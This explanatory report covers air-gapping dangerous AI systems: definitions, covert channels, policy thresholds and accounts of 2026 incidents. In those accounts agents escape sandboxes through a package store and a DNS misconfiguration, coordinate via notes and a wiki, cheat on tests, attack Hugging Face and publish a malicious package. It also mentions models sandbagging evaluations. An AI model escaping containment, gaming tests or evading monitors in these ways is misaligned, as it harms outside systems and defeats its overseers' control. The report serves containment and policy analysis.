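# Air-gapping dangerous AI systems: how it is done, how law could require it, and where it fails

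## What an air gap is and what it could protect against

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a computer system and outside networks. To move data into or out of an air-gapped system, someone must carry it across by hand on a USB drive or disk. Air gaps are common in classified government networks and in the control systems of industrial plants. In 2026 they were also proposed for artificial intelligence, after AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly sealed test environments, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* recounted. That October, 463 experts from 34 countries signed an open letter asking organisations to start by air-gapping any model able to carry out cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*.

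A trained AI model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights. Developers set them by running enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusting the numbers a little at a time. Shakudo, an AI infrastructure vendor, says the weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up roughly 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The most capable models are probably much larger, though their makers seldom publish the size. Using the weights to compute an answer to a question is called inference, and it needs no internet connection. A program that normally sends its questions to a cloud service can send them to a machine in the same building and work as before.

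An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. The model only produces text. Software around it runs some of that text as commands and feeds the results back, which lets the model write files, search the web or log in to other computers.

### How complete the disconnection has to be

The official American definition comes from the 2015 glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for the US government's most sensitive systems. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2020) repeats it. Two systems have an air gap between them if "they are not connected physically" and any logical connection between them "is not automated", meaning that data crosses only by hand and under human control. The ban on automation matters because a script that moved files across every night would be a slow network connection.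 An attacker who could place a file in its queue could get it across without anyone inside making a mistake.

The definition leaves out wireless connections. In 2022 a working group of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that writes rules for issuing web security certificates, discussed the omission. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, quotes a colleague, Ben Wilson, who proposed adding the words "or wirelessly". TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* already includes wireless links. A modern server may contain a Wi-Fi chip that its buyer didn't ask for, so only the stricter wording is useful.

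Commercial usage is much looser. IBM's *What is an air gap?* describes physical, logical and cloud air gaps, and concedes that the logical and cloud kinds "offer less robust security". Coverage of the AI debate is already loose too. In reporting the October letter, dpa-AFX explained air gapping as isolating a computer "physically or logically", while NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* explained it as cutting the model off physically. A company could meet the demand as dpa-AFX worded it by changing some settings, without unplugging any cables.

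Even a strict definition leaves open where the boundary runs. A developer will usually want to disconnect one or more data centres rather than a single computer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) takes its name from Security Level 5, the highest of the research institute RAND's five levels of protection for model weights. It specifies an "air-gapped" network that may span distant sites, including offices in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. If those links run over a telephone company's fibre, the network is physically connected to the outside, and the encryption equipment at each end keeps it separate. The standard is stricter about the machines that hold the weights. They sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, and any transfer out of an enclave above a set bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

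### Weaker arrangements that share the name

A true air gap leaves no network route between a system and the outside. For data to cross, a person or procedure usually has to fail. For example, an employee might carry in an infected drive, a technician might plug in a cable for an afternoon, or a spy might walk out with a disk. Data can also cross through unusual physical signals, such as sound or stray radio emissions, but this requires equipment or infected machines close by.

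A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and a detector at the other, and nothing at the detector's end can send light back. The link is still a physical route, and data can cross it in the permitted direction without anything failing. Data can cross in the forbidden direction only if the hardware is faulty, or if somebody installed it backwards or ran a second cable around it. Buyers have to check how a product enforces the single direction. A satellite receiver with no transmitting circuitry cannot transmit, but a network card that only software blocks from transmitting can do so if the software changes, and it gives no more protection than a firewall. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) relies on data diodes in its facility design.

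Logical isolation uses software settings to separate a system whose hardware still has a physical route to the outside. OPSWAT, a security vendor, gives firewalls and VLANs as examples. VLANs divide one physical network into several that behave as if they were separate. A single wrong firewall rule, stolen administrator password or unpatched flaw in the equipment is enough to open the route, and an attacker can do this remotely. IBM argues that logical isolation makes it far easier to keep software and hardware up to date. This matters because a machine behind an air gap may run for months with flaws that connected machines have long since patched.

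A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which a program or an AI agent runs, usually isolated by software. Some sandboxes have no network access, but many can connect to a short list of permitted services, such as a store of software packages that an agent needs to write and test code. The only barrier on that connection is whatever checks the traffic, so an attacker or the agent needs to find only one flaw, either in those checks or in a permitted service. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox in July 2026 through a previously unknown vulnerability.

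### The confinement problem and the AI in a box

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described the difficulty with permitted services. A customer gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. The program needs the data to do its work, but the customer wants to be certain that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and listed ways the program could leak the data. It could write the data to a file, send a message, or encode the data in the bill for its services, which the owner must see. A strict format for the bill would reduce that leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" but would not eliminate it.

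Two of his examples are subtler. On many systems, a program cannot open a file while another program is writing to it. A program can therefore send a 1 by holding a file open for writing and a 0 by closing it, while a second program reads each bit by trying to open the same file. Using two more files to keep time, they can send a stream of bits without either writing any data for the other to read. A program can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, and a second program running at the same time can detect the slowdowns. This signal is noisy, but with suitable coding the programs can communicate reliably however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

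Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which are "those not intended for information transfer at all". Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would be enough to close them, but he dismissed it as "quite impractical" because on a shared computer even a request to open a file is such a call. He instead proposed transitivity, the rule that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that second program must be confined too. A sandbox with a list of permitted services has to satisfy this rule for each service, and a package store that can reach the internet does not satisfy it.

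An air gap can be understood as Lampson's rule of total isolation applied to a whole site instead of a single program. Programs inside the site may call one another freely, but none can call anything outside it. This makes an otherwise impractical rule workable, though the site loses access to every outside service.

According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably. Lampson had suggested settling for a cap on how much data a covert channel could carry, and the bandwidth limit in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies the same idea to ordinary traffic. Still, attackers seldom choose covert channels first. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out that a malicious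 user with a high clearance does not need them, because he can read the secret data directly.

Writers on advanced AI took up the idea, but where Lampson's untrusted program was a tool of an owner waiting outside for the data, theirs might have aims of its own. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, started from the premise that machines could come to exceed human intelligence and would then have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. They examined one way of limiting such a machine, an "Oracle AI" that acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow design presented considerable challenges. One is that the answers are, in Lampson's terms, a legitimate channel. This channel cannot be closed, because without answers there is no reason to build the machine, and anyone who acts on an answer lets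 the machine affect the world outside the box.

### Four dangers

Proposals to air-gap AI are meant to address at least four different harms, and the case for disconnection is much stronger for some than for others.

An air gap could protect a model's weights from theft. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without any company monitoring its use, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. RAND describes the result as a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". An air gap is about as strong a defence as possible against a thief working over the internet, because there is nothing to connect to. The thief must instead recruit an insider or enter the building. An air gap protects the weights better than it protects the techniques used to build the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that these techniques are spread over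 code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A rival with enough computing power could use them to train a similar model.

An outsider might tamper with the model instead of copying it, for example by planting a hidden behaviour that a certain phrase triggers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, lists the sabotage or poisoning of training runs as a threat, alongside theft and attacks on the hardware and its built-in software. An air gap stops the attacker from logging in, but staff can still carry in material that has been tampered with. Training a model requires a vast quantity of outside material, as well as chips and software made by other firms.

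An air gap stops an AI agent from attacking outside systems, such as a hospital's or a bank's, by cutting the route its commands would take. This works whatever the model's abilities or aims, which is the main appeal of an air gap for people who do not trust the other safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) treats a substantial share of near-term cyber risk from AI as a problem of containment and deployment. It adds that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). However, an air gap protects only the systems outside it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. An air gap around the company would not have prevented this, because the agent and the code would both have been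 inside it.

A model's answers can be dangerous even if the air gap works as intended. The model might explain to a user how to make a pathogen more transmissible, or write working attack software.

The table sets the arrangements against the four dangers. One-way links take two rows because the direction changes nearly everything.

| Arrangement | Theft of the weights | Tampering | Action on outside systems | Dangerous knowledge in answers |
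|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Strong against remote theft, weaker against insiders | Strong against remote access, weak against tainted material carried in | Strong | Weak |
| One-way link, inward | Strong against remote theft | Weak: the link can bring in tainted data | Strong | Weak |
| One-way link, outward | Weak: the link can carry the weights out | Strong against remote access | Partial: the model can send but gets no reply | Weak |
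| Logical isolation | Holds until a setting, password or program fails | Same | Same | Weak |
| Sandbox with permitted services | As weak as the weakest service | Same | Same | Weak |

The final column is the same in every row because the arrangements in the table restrict machines, and people can still leave with what they have learned. A page of plain text takes up about three kilobytes, so the 140-gigabyte file in Shakudo's example is the size of about 47 million pages. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of that file for months would let a two-page recipe through instantly, and a user could copy the recipe by hand anyway.

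The CNSS glossary also defines a system's *logical perimeter*, in an entry that NIST, the US standards agency, has adopted. The perimeter extends to all intended users, directly or indirectly connected, who receive the system's output without reliable human review. The place where that review happens is commonly called the "air gap". By this definition, if staff in a sealed building read a model's unreviewed answers and remember them when they go home, the model's perimeter extends to all of those staff. Moving the perimeter back requires a competent person to review the answers first, which is slow and becomes unworkable at the volume of a commercial service.

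The other remedies have little to do with networks. An operator can restrict who can query the model, or developers can limit the model's knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes techniques for reducing text models' knowledge of biological hazards.

Some organisations air-gap AI to protect their own data, not because they are worried about the model. In *Securing Intelligence*, an MIT report, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for air-gapped language models on grounds of data sovereignty, security and privacy. They want to protect the user's data, which a cloud service would otherwise receive with every question. The equipment may look much the same as that used to contain a dangerous model, but an operator that only wants to keep its documents private has no particular reason to check what the model tells its staff.

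## Deciding which AI systems to disconnect

An operator that disconnects models to contain them, rather than to keep its own documents private, has to decide which ones need containing. Most models, such as spam filters and translation tools, could do little damage on an open network, so disconnecting them would waste money. The best-known proposal singles out "cyber-capable" models, but its signatories did not define the term.

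### The October 2026 open letter

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) recommends that organisations "developing, deploying, and testing cyber-capable AI models" immediately adopt high-assurance containment systems and "initially default to airgapping" the models. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI. Infocom, a Greek outlet, reported 499 signatures. Other counts are lower, including 420 on the letter's own site at one stage, apparently because people kept signing.

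Some news reports described the letter's request too narrowly. In one passage, NDTV limited it to testing, but the letter also covers deployment, including models that staff or customers already use. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* described the request as covering "frontier" models, but the letter sets no minimum size, so it would also cover a small model built for hacking.

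The letter makes no exceptions, even for companies that use these models to repair their own software or for products already on sale. But the signatories recommended air-gapping for "the short term", and they want an international body to standardise forms of containment that allow more outside access, including internet access. For models that stay connected, they want the range of permitted actions balanced against researchers' limited ability to predict whether those actions will cause a security failure. The letter gives no date or test for ending the default, so a company could decide for itself that the short term was over and reconnect its model.

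The letter also describes an air gap loosely, as "disconnecting from the internet". A model with a private line to another company's network would fit that description but not the official American definition.

Finally, the signatories want organisations to report containment failures to the international body, which would eventually make them public. Toby Walsh, a signatory at the University of New South Wales, compared this to independent investigations of aviation accidents, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*. He also thought that isolating the test environment from the internet could have prevented the July breach of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models. Infocom noted that the letter has no legal force.

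Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. According to CNA, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. This is a poor reason to reject the recommendation, because an air gap is an engineering remedy. The letter acknowledges that the incidents could be seen as a lapse in standard security practice. CNA also reported that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the existing AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

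A more serious objection comes from people who defend networks. In August 2026 OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter warning that AI-enabled attacks would soon become far more widespread and put hospitals and water treatment plants at risk. More than 150 other organisations joined it, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and one of its principles was that more defenders should get access to cyber-capable AI, as TechInformed reported. An air gap makes that difficult. A hospital could carry its source code into a sealed facility for a model to examine, but the model could not watch the hospital's live network for intruders. Attackers who had downloaded a comparable model would not face this restriction. The October signatories would presumably answer that defenders can have connected models once somebody has worked out how to contain them, but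 defenders would have to wait until then.

### Four ways to draw the line

A capability threshold requires a model to be disconnected once tests show that it can do something dangerous. This is the obvious way to define "cyber-capable", but the threshold has to specify how difficult the task must be. Infocom took the term to mean models that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and many ordinary coding models can do that to some extent. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running when its models escaped in July, measures how many of 898 real vulnerabilities AI agents can turn into working attacks. A regulator could set the threshold at a certain share of them, or at success against particularly well-defended systems.

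OpenAI and Anthropic already have thresholds of this kind. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for responding to dangerous abilities, called the highest level of cyber ability "Critical". A model would reach that level if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it could devise and carry out a novel attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had to have safeguards in place before releasing a model at the level below, "High", and during development as well for a model at Critical.

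Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. CB-2 covers help to better-resourced teams with expert support in making novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. The safeguards for CB-1 include tighter security for the model's weights and the use of classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous questions and answers. The safeguards for CB-2 would have to hold against more expert and better-funded adversaries.

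None of these thresholds requires a company to disconnect a model from networks. A company can keep a model online after it crosses a threshold if the company judges its other safeguards good enough. A law that used these thresholds would therefore have to add a requirement to disconnect.

A capability threshold can catch a dangerous model regardless of its size or what its developer calls it. But it can miss a dangerous model if the testers give the model poor tools or too little time, or if the model detects the test and performs below its ability. Users may also find abilities after release that the testers missed. The company that wants to sell the model usually runs the tests, so outsiders have grounds to dispute a low score.

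People can also accept a score but disagree about how to respond to it. Security executives who signed the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* agreed that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws in software, but asked the US government to lift export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. They also wanted an open, scientific process for assessing such risks in future.

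The biggest problem with capability thresholds is timing. Someone has to run the model to find out what it can do, and the July escape happened during such a test. The developer therefore cannot use a threshold to decide how to isolate the model for its first test.

Selecting by application avoids the wait, because models that people use for offensive cyber work, pathogen design or weapons are disconnected from the start. A buyer can write the requirement into a contract before the model exists. This approach covers small specialised models that would do badly on a general test, and it would have covered OpenAI's July test, which was designed as offensive cyber work. It would miss a general coding agent that started hacking during another task.

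Applications are also easy to relabel. A model that finds a security flaw for a company that wants to fix it can find the same flaw for a thief, and a developer could describe writing attack software as security testing. Vaccine research may need the same predictions about a virus as an attempt to make it spread more easily. A regulator who relied on the stated purpose would spend much of their time arguing about intentions.

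Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, is much harder to argue about. For a typical language model, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer can work this out before training starts, and an inspector can compare the answer with the number of chips and the length of the run. These advantages help explain why legislators have used compute thresholds in AI statutes. A compute threshold also catches large models with dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

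Training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a small model is. A biology model with 10 billion weights, trained on a trillion units of genetic sequence, would take about 6 × 10²² operations to train. That is roughly a hundredth of what a large language model might take, though the biology model might be far more useful to someone designing a virus. Better training methods also let developers get more ability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold misses more capable models as time passes. Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, can give a small model abilities that first required a much larger one. Developers could dispute whether the larger model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total, and whether later rounds of training should count too.

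The remaining option is to select by stage, and to disconnect models during training, testing, internal use or public release. The case for disconnection is strongest during testing. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says the appropriate environment for a test like OpenAI's is "completely air-gapped away from the internet". During testing, the developer does not yet know what the model can do, and the model may be running without its usual protections. To measure its models' full cyber abilities, for example, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers it uses in its products. The case for disconnecting models during training is similar, because their abilities change during the run.

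This approach needs no measurement and works on the first day. But a company's own staff may use a model for months before customers can, and a rule that ended with testing would miss this internal use. The Center for AI Safety observed that the 2026 escapes had heightened concern about it. The stages also overlap, since a company can have a model writing its software while still training and testing that model. The rule would need to cover outside firms that run tests, too. Infocom reported that in the three incidents Anthropic found among 141,006 test runs, a partner had accidentally left the test environment connected.

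A workable rule would probably combine these methods. Developers could keep every new model offline until it had been through its first tests if it was trained with more than a certain amount of compute, or if it was smaller but meant for hacking or pathogen work. The results would determine whether the model could be connected. If the tests showed it was dangerous, it would already be behind an air gap, and nobody would have to retrieve it. Developers would still benefit from low scores for dangerous capabilities, so outsiders would need to run or check the tests.

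### Disconnecting the targets instead

Erik Vaughan, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, would disconnect the systems that AI models could harm rather than the models themselves. In a conference keynote described in Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, he argued that making AI models trustworthy is a research problem with no deadline, while limiting what they can reach is an engineering problem with known solutions. He would take a system off the public internet only if a stranger who seized it could endanger many lives. His list consists of power grid control, water and sewage treatment, national payment settlement, air traffic control, emergency dispatch centres, and the command and control of weapons.

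His first rule is that nothing from outside may get into these systems. They would run on separate networks with dedicated lines, and any data that had to leave would go through a data diode. Some complain that private lines cost too much, but he replies that power companies own so much unused optical fibre along their routes that they rent it out.

The second rule bans AI from the isolated networks, where an agent would already be on the protected side of the air gap. Vaughan pointed to companies selling agent platforms for "fully disconnected" use in critical infrastructure. He cited joint advice from CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) to pass data out of the plant to a separate AI system. A one-way link then lets the model read the data but not send commands to the controls.

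Vaughan argued that the matter is urgent because older defences relied on attackers being short of time. A skilled person used to need weeks to find one badly configured machine, and AI agents can now do the searching. He cited a July 2026 attack in Taiwan in which up to eight agents, working almost autonomously, hit the government's email system, the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

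Vaughan's other example did not involve AI. On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit more than thirty small water systems in Minnesota, whose controllers were connected through mobile modems with default passwords. The attackers locked operators out of the equipment and caused flooding and losses of water pressure, and at least one facility went offline entirely, according to Blaze Media's *Now that everything is computer, it only takes one disgruntled employee* (2026). Computertrends reported that CISA then advised operators to take such systems off the internet as soon as possible, which matches Vaughan's view for water systems.

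He accepts that an air gap can be crossed, as it was when the Stuxnet worm reached Iran's isolated nuclear site at Natanz. But he thinks the gap still changes the kind of attack that can succeed, because breaching an isolated system takes a person with a plan and physical access, while software can get into a connected one by accident. India's experience fits this. Its air force chief said that the country's defence networks were already air-gapped and that the danger now came from insiders, according to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*.

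Vaughan is less convincing on where to put the boundary. In 2021 an attack on the billing system of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, stopped deliveries although the pipeline's controls were not affected. He concludes that the air gap should surround only the equipment that could cause physical damage. But an air gap around the pipeline's controls would not have kept the fuel moving, because the company stopped it in response to the attack on its billing system. Operators who follow his advice would also have to make sure the plant can run without its connected office systems.

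Many operators also believe they have an air gap when they don't. In Help Net Security's *The air gap is a myth and other OT security truths* (2026), Benjamin Bachmann, head of information security at the industrial services company Bilfinger, calls the air gap "the unicorn of industrial security". In his experience, the belief lasts until somebody opens a cabinet and finds a forgotten mobile-network dongle. A CISA report on election systems, which Vaughan himself cites, found that air gaps were often only assumed, and that assessors took full control of networks within hours or days.

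Bachmann also warns against plans that halt production to contain an attack, because an attacker could then stop production just by triggering the plan. This is a reason to separate the controls permanently, so that the plant can keep running during an attack, rather than rely on staff to disconnect them in an emergency.

Vaughan's proposal and the open letter each cover most of the cases the other misses. Vaughan's plan would not have protected Hugging Face in July, because Hugging Face is not on his list of systems to disconnect. Air-gapping AI models would not have helped the Minnesota water systems, since their attackers didn't need AI. Disconnecting the targets also protects them from models that developers no longer control. Bengio warned in Fortune (2026) that users can strip the safeguards from downloadable models, but those models cannot reach a water plant with no outside connection.

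The two proposals differ more in who has to act. A small number of companies build the most capable models, and a government could deal with each of them individually. The United States alone has roughly 50,000 community water systems, many with hardly any technical staff. But a utility can disconnect its own controls without waiting for a law or a treaty, which is one of Vaughan's main arguments for his plan.

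The open letter and Vaughan's rules conflict in one case. A power company that installed an AI agent on its isolated control network would be following the open letter, because the agent would have no internet connection, but it would be breaking Vaughan's second rule. Vaughan has the stronger argument here, because the air gap would protect everyone except the company's own customers, whose electricity would depend on the agent.

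### Four systems sorted

How much isolation a system needs depends on the harm people fear from it and on how much its work requires a connection. The table applies this to four imaginary systems.

| System | Main harm feared | Need for a connection | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber model under test | It attacks outside systems | None, if testers copy the targets inside | Air gap |
| Pathogen-related biology model | Dangerous knowledge in its answers, theft of the weights | Low | Air gap, plus vetted users and reviewed answers |
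| Public assistant | Misuse by customers, harmful actions through its tools | Essential | Logical isolation, with tools in a sandbox |
| Intelligence-analysis model | Leak of classified data | New reports must keep coming in | Air gap, or an inward one-way link |

The decision to disconnect is easiest for the cyber model, because its job during the test is to attack targets, and the testers can build copies of those targets inside the facility. Some results will be less realistic, because a copied company is simpler than a real one, but that is a small drawback compared with letting the model practise on real companies.

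A biology model might predict how changes to a virus's genes would affect its spread. Researchers can bring in genetic databases on disk, so disconnecting the model disrupts their work little. Its answers are still dangerous after disconnection, so the operator also needs to check who uses the model and have a specialist review what leaves the building. The operator should also keep the model disconnected from equipment that makes DNA, even inside the building, so that a person has to approve each order. If the weights are already public, air-gapping one copy achieves almost nothing, because others can run their own copies.

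The public assistant cannot be air-gapped, because its customers reach it over the internet. Robert Barton of the network equipment company Cisco said in IT Brew's *Network segmentation, MCP, and how to make AI trustworthy* (2026) that companies want to keep AI tools in sandboxes, but the models may sit in the cloud and staff need them for work that a strict sandbox would prevent. The operator can still restrict which services the assistant's tools may contact and keep it away from sensitive data. If the assistant is also cyber-capable, the open letter's default would take it off the market until there was an approved way to contain it. The signatories may not have intended that, but their recommendation covers deployment and makes no exception for public assistants.

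The intelligence-analysis model reads and summarises classified reports. It may be ordinary in ability and size, so neither a capability threshold nor a compute threshold would select it. The reason to isolate it is the classified data it handles. In *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models*, Galpin-Swan (2026) explains that reliance on outside providers falls as the security classification rises, and that systems at the highest levels may be fully disconnected. He works for a company that sells such systems, but governments apply the same principle to other classified computers. Analysts need fresh reports, which an inward one-way link could deliver, provided that staff check the incoming material for planted documents.

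The first and third systems could be the same model a few weeks apart. A developer tests a new model behind an air gap and, if the results are good enough, sells access to it as an assistant. Connecting it requires a new decision, based on the test results and the tools the assistant will have. If the developer later gives the assistant a command line or trains it further, the old results no longer apply, and the new version should go back behind the air gap for testing.

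## Training and testing a model without the internet

When AI models escaped from test and training environments in 2026, their developers had generally believed the models could not reach the open internet. That belief depended on a service, a setting or a contractor working as expected. Some escapes required considerable skill from the model, while others resulted from ordinary mistakes that would have let out almost any program.

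### OpenAI's package store

OpenAI ran its models' commands on virtual computers in the cloud and switched off internet access for some tasks, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them contact Artifactory, a store of software packages that it hosted on its own network. Artifactory had its own route to the internet for fetching new packages, an arrangement that Lampson's transitivity rule forbids. OpenAI assumed that agents could use the store only to install software, but they found flaws that let them send other requests to the internet through it.

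The escape began during training in the spring, though news reports usually date it to July. An agent left the first note for other agents in the store on 12 May, and on 26 May an agent used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. The managers who handled an outage of the store in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing there, so they treated the outage as a narrower security problem. Their staff removed exposed passwords, blocked one known attack and rebuilt the store. On 8 July, the day OpenAI recorded the rebuild as complete, agents got back onto the internet through the store. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about but left the store connected to the outside, so the agents only had to find new flaws.

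By then OpenAI was running the ExploitGym hacking test. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. The attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, and some agents that read the messages declined to take part. But an isolated environment has to contain even the most persistent agent inside it.

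The agents were mostly trying to cheat on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise the agents' scores.

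OpenAI had other safeguards it wasn't using. It later found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. On a crude calculation, a hundredfold reduction would still have left seven attackers out of 700. A developer also can't rely on such safeguards when a test is meant to measure what the model can do without them.

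OpenAI had not run its monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these tests either. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, asked why the agents had any way out and told The Stack that they did not need a live connection to get packages. They could have sent requests to people or other agents outside, who would have put the packages in a store that the test agents could read but not write to. He added that high-security tests normally sit behind a hardware data diode. Requesting packages this way would slow down an agent that needed an unusual one,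 but OpenAI could have stocked the common ones in advance. A read-only store would also have stopped the agents from leaving notes in it.

Most of what the public knows about these events comes from OpenAI. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms of the METR and Redwood investigation and supplied data on only one week of the agents' activity. If so, OpenAI's account of May and June has had little independent checking. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that researchers found agents had also been posting on a German wiki in that period about getting around sandbox restrictions. On 19 June one agent noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and an agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

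### Tests that a contractor left online

In Anthropic's three breaches, the models got online without having to defeat any barrier. Anthropic had wrongly assumed that its testing partner's environment was offline. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store of software for the Python programming language. The package reached 15 systems before it was removed, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

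Three breaches in about 141,000 test runs is a low rate, roughly one in 47,000, but a developer that runs this many tests should expect rare failures. Two of the affected companies learned of the breach from Anthropic, so counting complaints from victims would have missed these two cases.

The partner was Irregular, an AI security firm. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* links the Anthropic incidents and a similar one at Meta to tests that Irregular ran. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had breached another company after a similar testing error.

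Irregular also told OpenAI on 29 July about an incident involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI said the models were looking for hidden information in a simulated network and had been told they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had put them online. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, so a model attacked the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Three competing developers therefore had incidents through the same contractor. A developer that hires an outside tester needs to do its own check of the tester's network or have the tests run on its own premises.

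Better training would have done little to prevent that mistake. In July, some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task before they attacked it, and developers can try to train a model to stop at that point. But the model in Irregular's test was attacking what it took to be its assigned target. A physical air gap would have made the coincidence of names harmless, because the model could not have reached the real website.

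Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used a sandbox based on the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute. Its Kimi K3 model got around the restrictions and copied test answers from the code-sharing site GitHub, InfoCom reported. Google has also reported an autonomous hacking incident, according to dpa-AFX, but the news agency did not identify the safeguard that failed, so the incident isn't evidence for or against any particular kind of isolation.

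### The September failure and the slow response

OpenAI responded to the July escape with stricter isolation, which it described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It designed the new controls so that no single compromised program or supporting service could give a model unauthorised internet access, but on 20 September an agent got online through a single gap.

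An OpenAI agent in training had to find biographical information, and when its search tools returned poor results, it looked for other ways to get the answer. Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה* reports that OpenAI had blocked ordinary web access but not DNS, the service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. OpenAI had assumed its network restrictions covered DNS too, but a misconfiguration let the agent use it to exchange messages with a public chatbot. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that the agent sent at least 20 queries, including "What is the capital of France".

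OpenAI's monitoring system detected the activity in about 15 minutes. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert on Slack within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and someone stopped it by hand more than two hours later. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the longer figure in its title.

Since August, OpenAI had expected staff who received a top-priority alert to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Staff acknowledged this alert quickly but were slow to stop the activity. If the rule applied, they missed the deadline by about two hours. Perhaps the reviewer thought that the automatic stop had worked.

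Even if the staff had followed the rule exactly, the agent could have been online for about 45 minutes, including the time before detection. On 11 July, agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and the next day they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. A response within 45 minutes would probably have been fast enough to interrupt that attack, but not to stop an agent from publishing a malicious package or sending out a stolen password. Staff can limit the damage after a barrier fails, but they respond too slowly to replace it.

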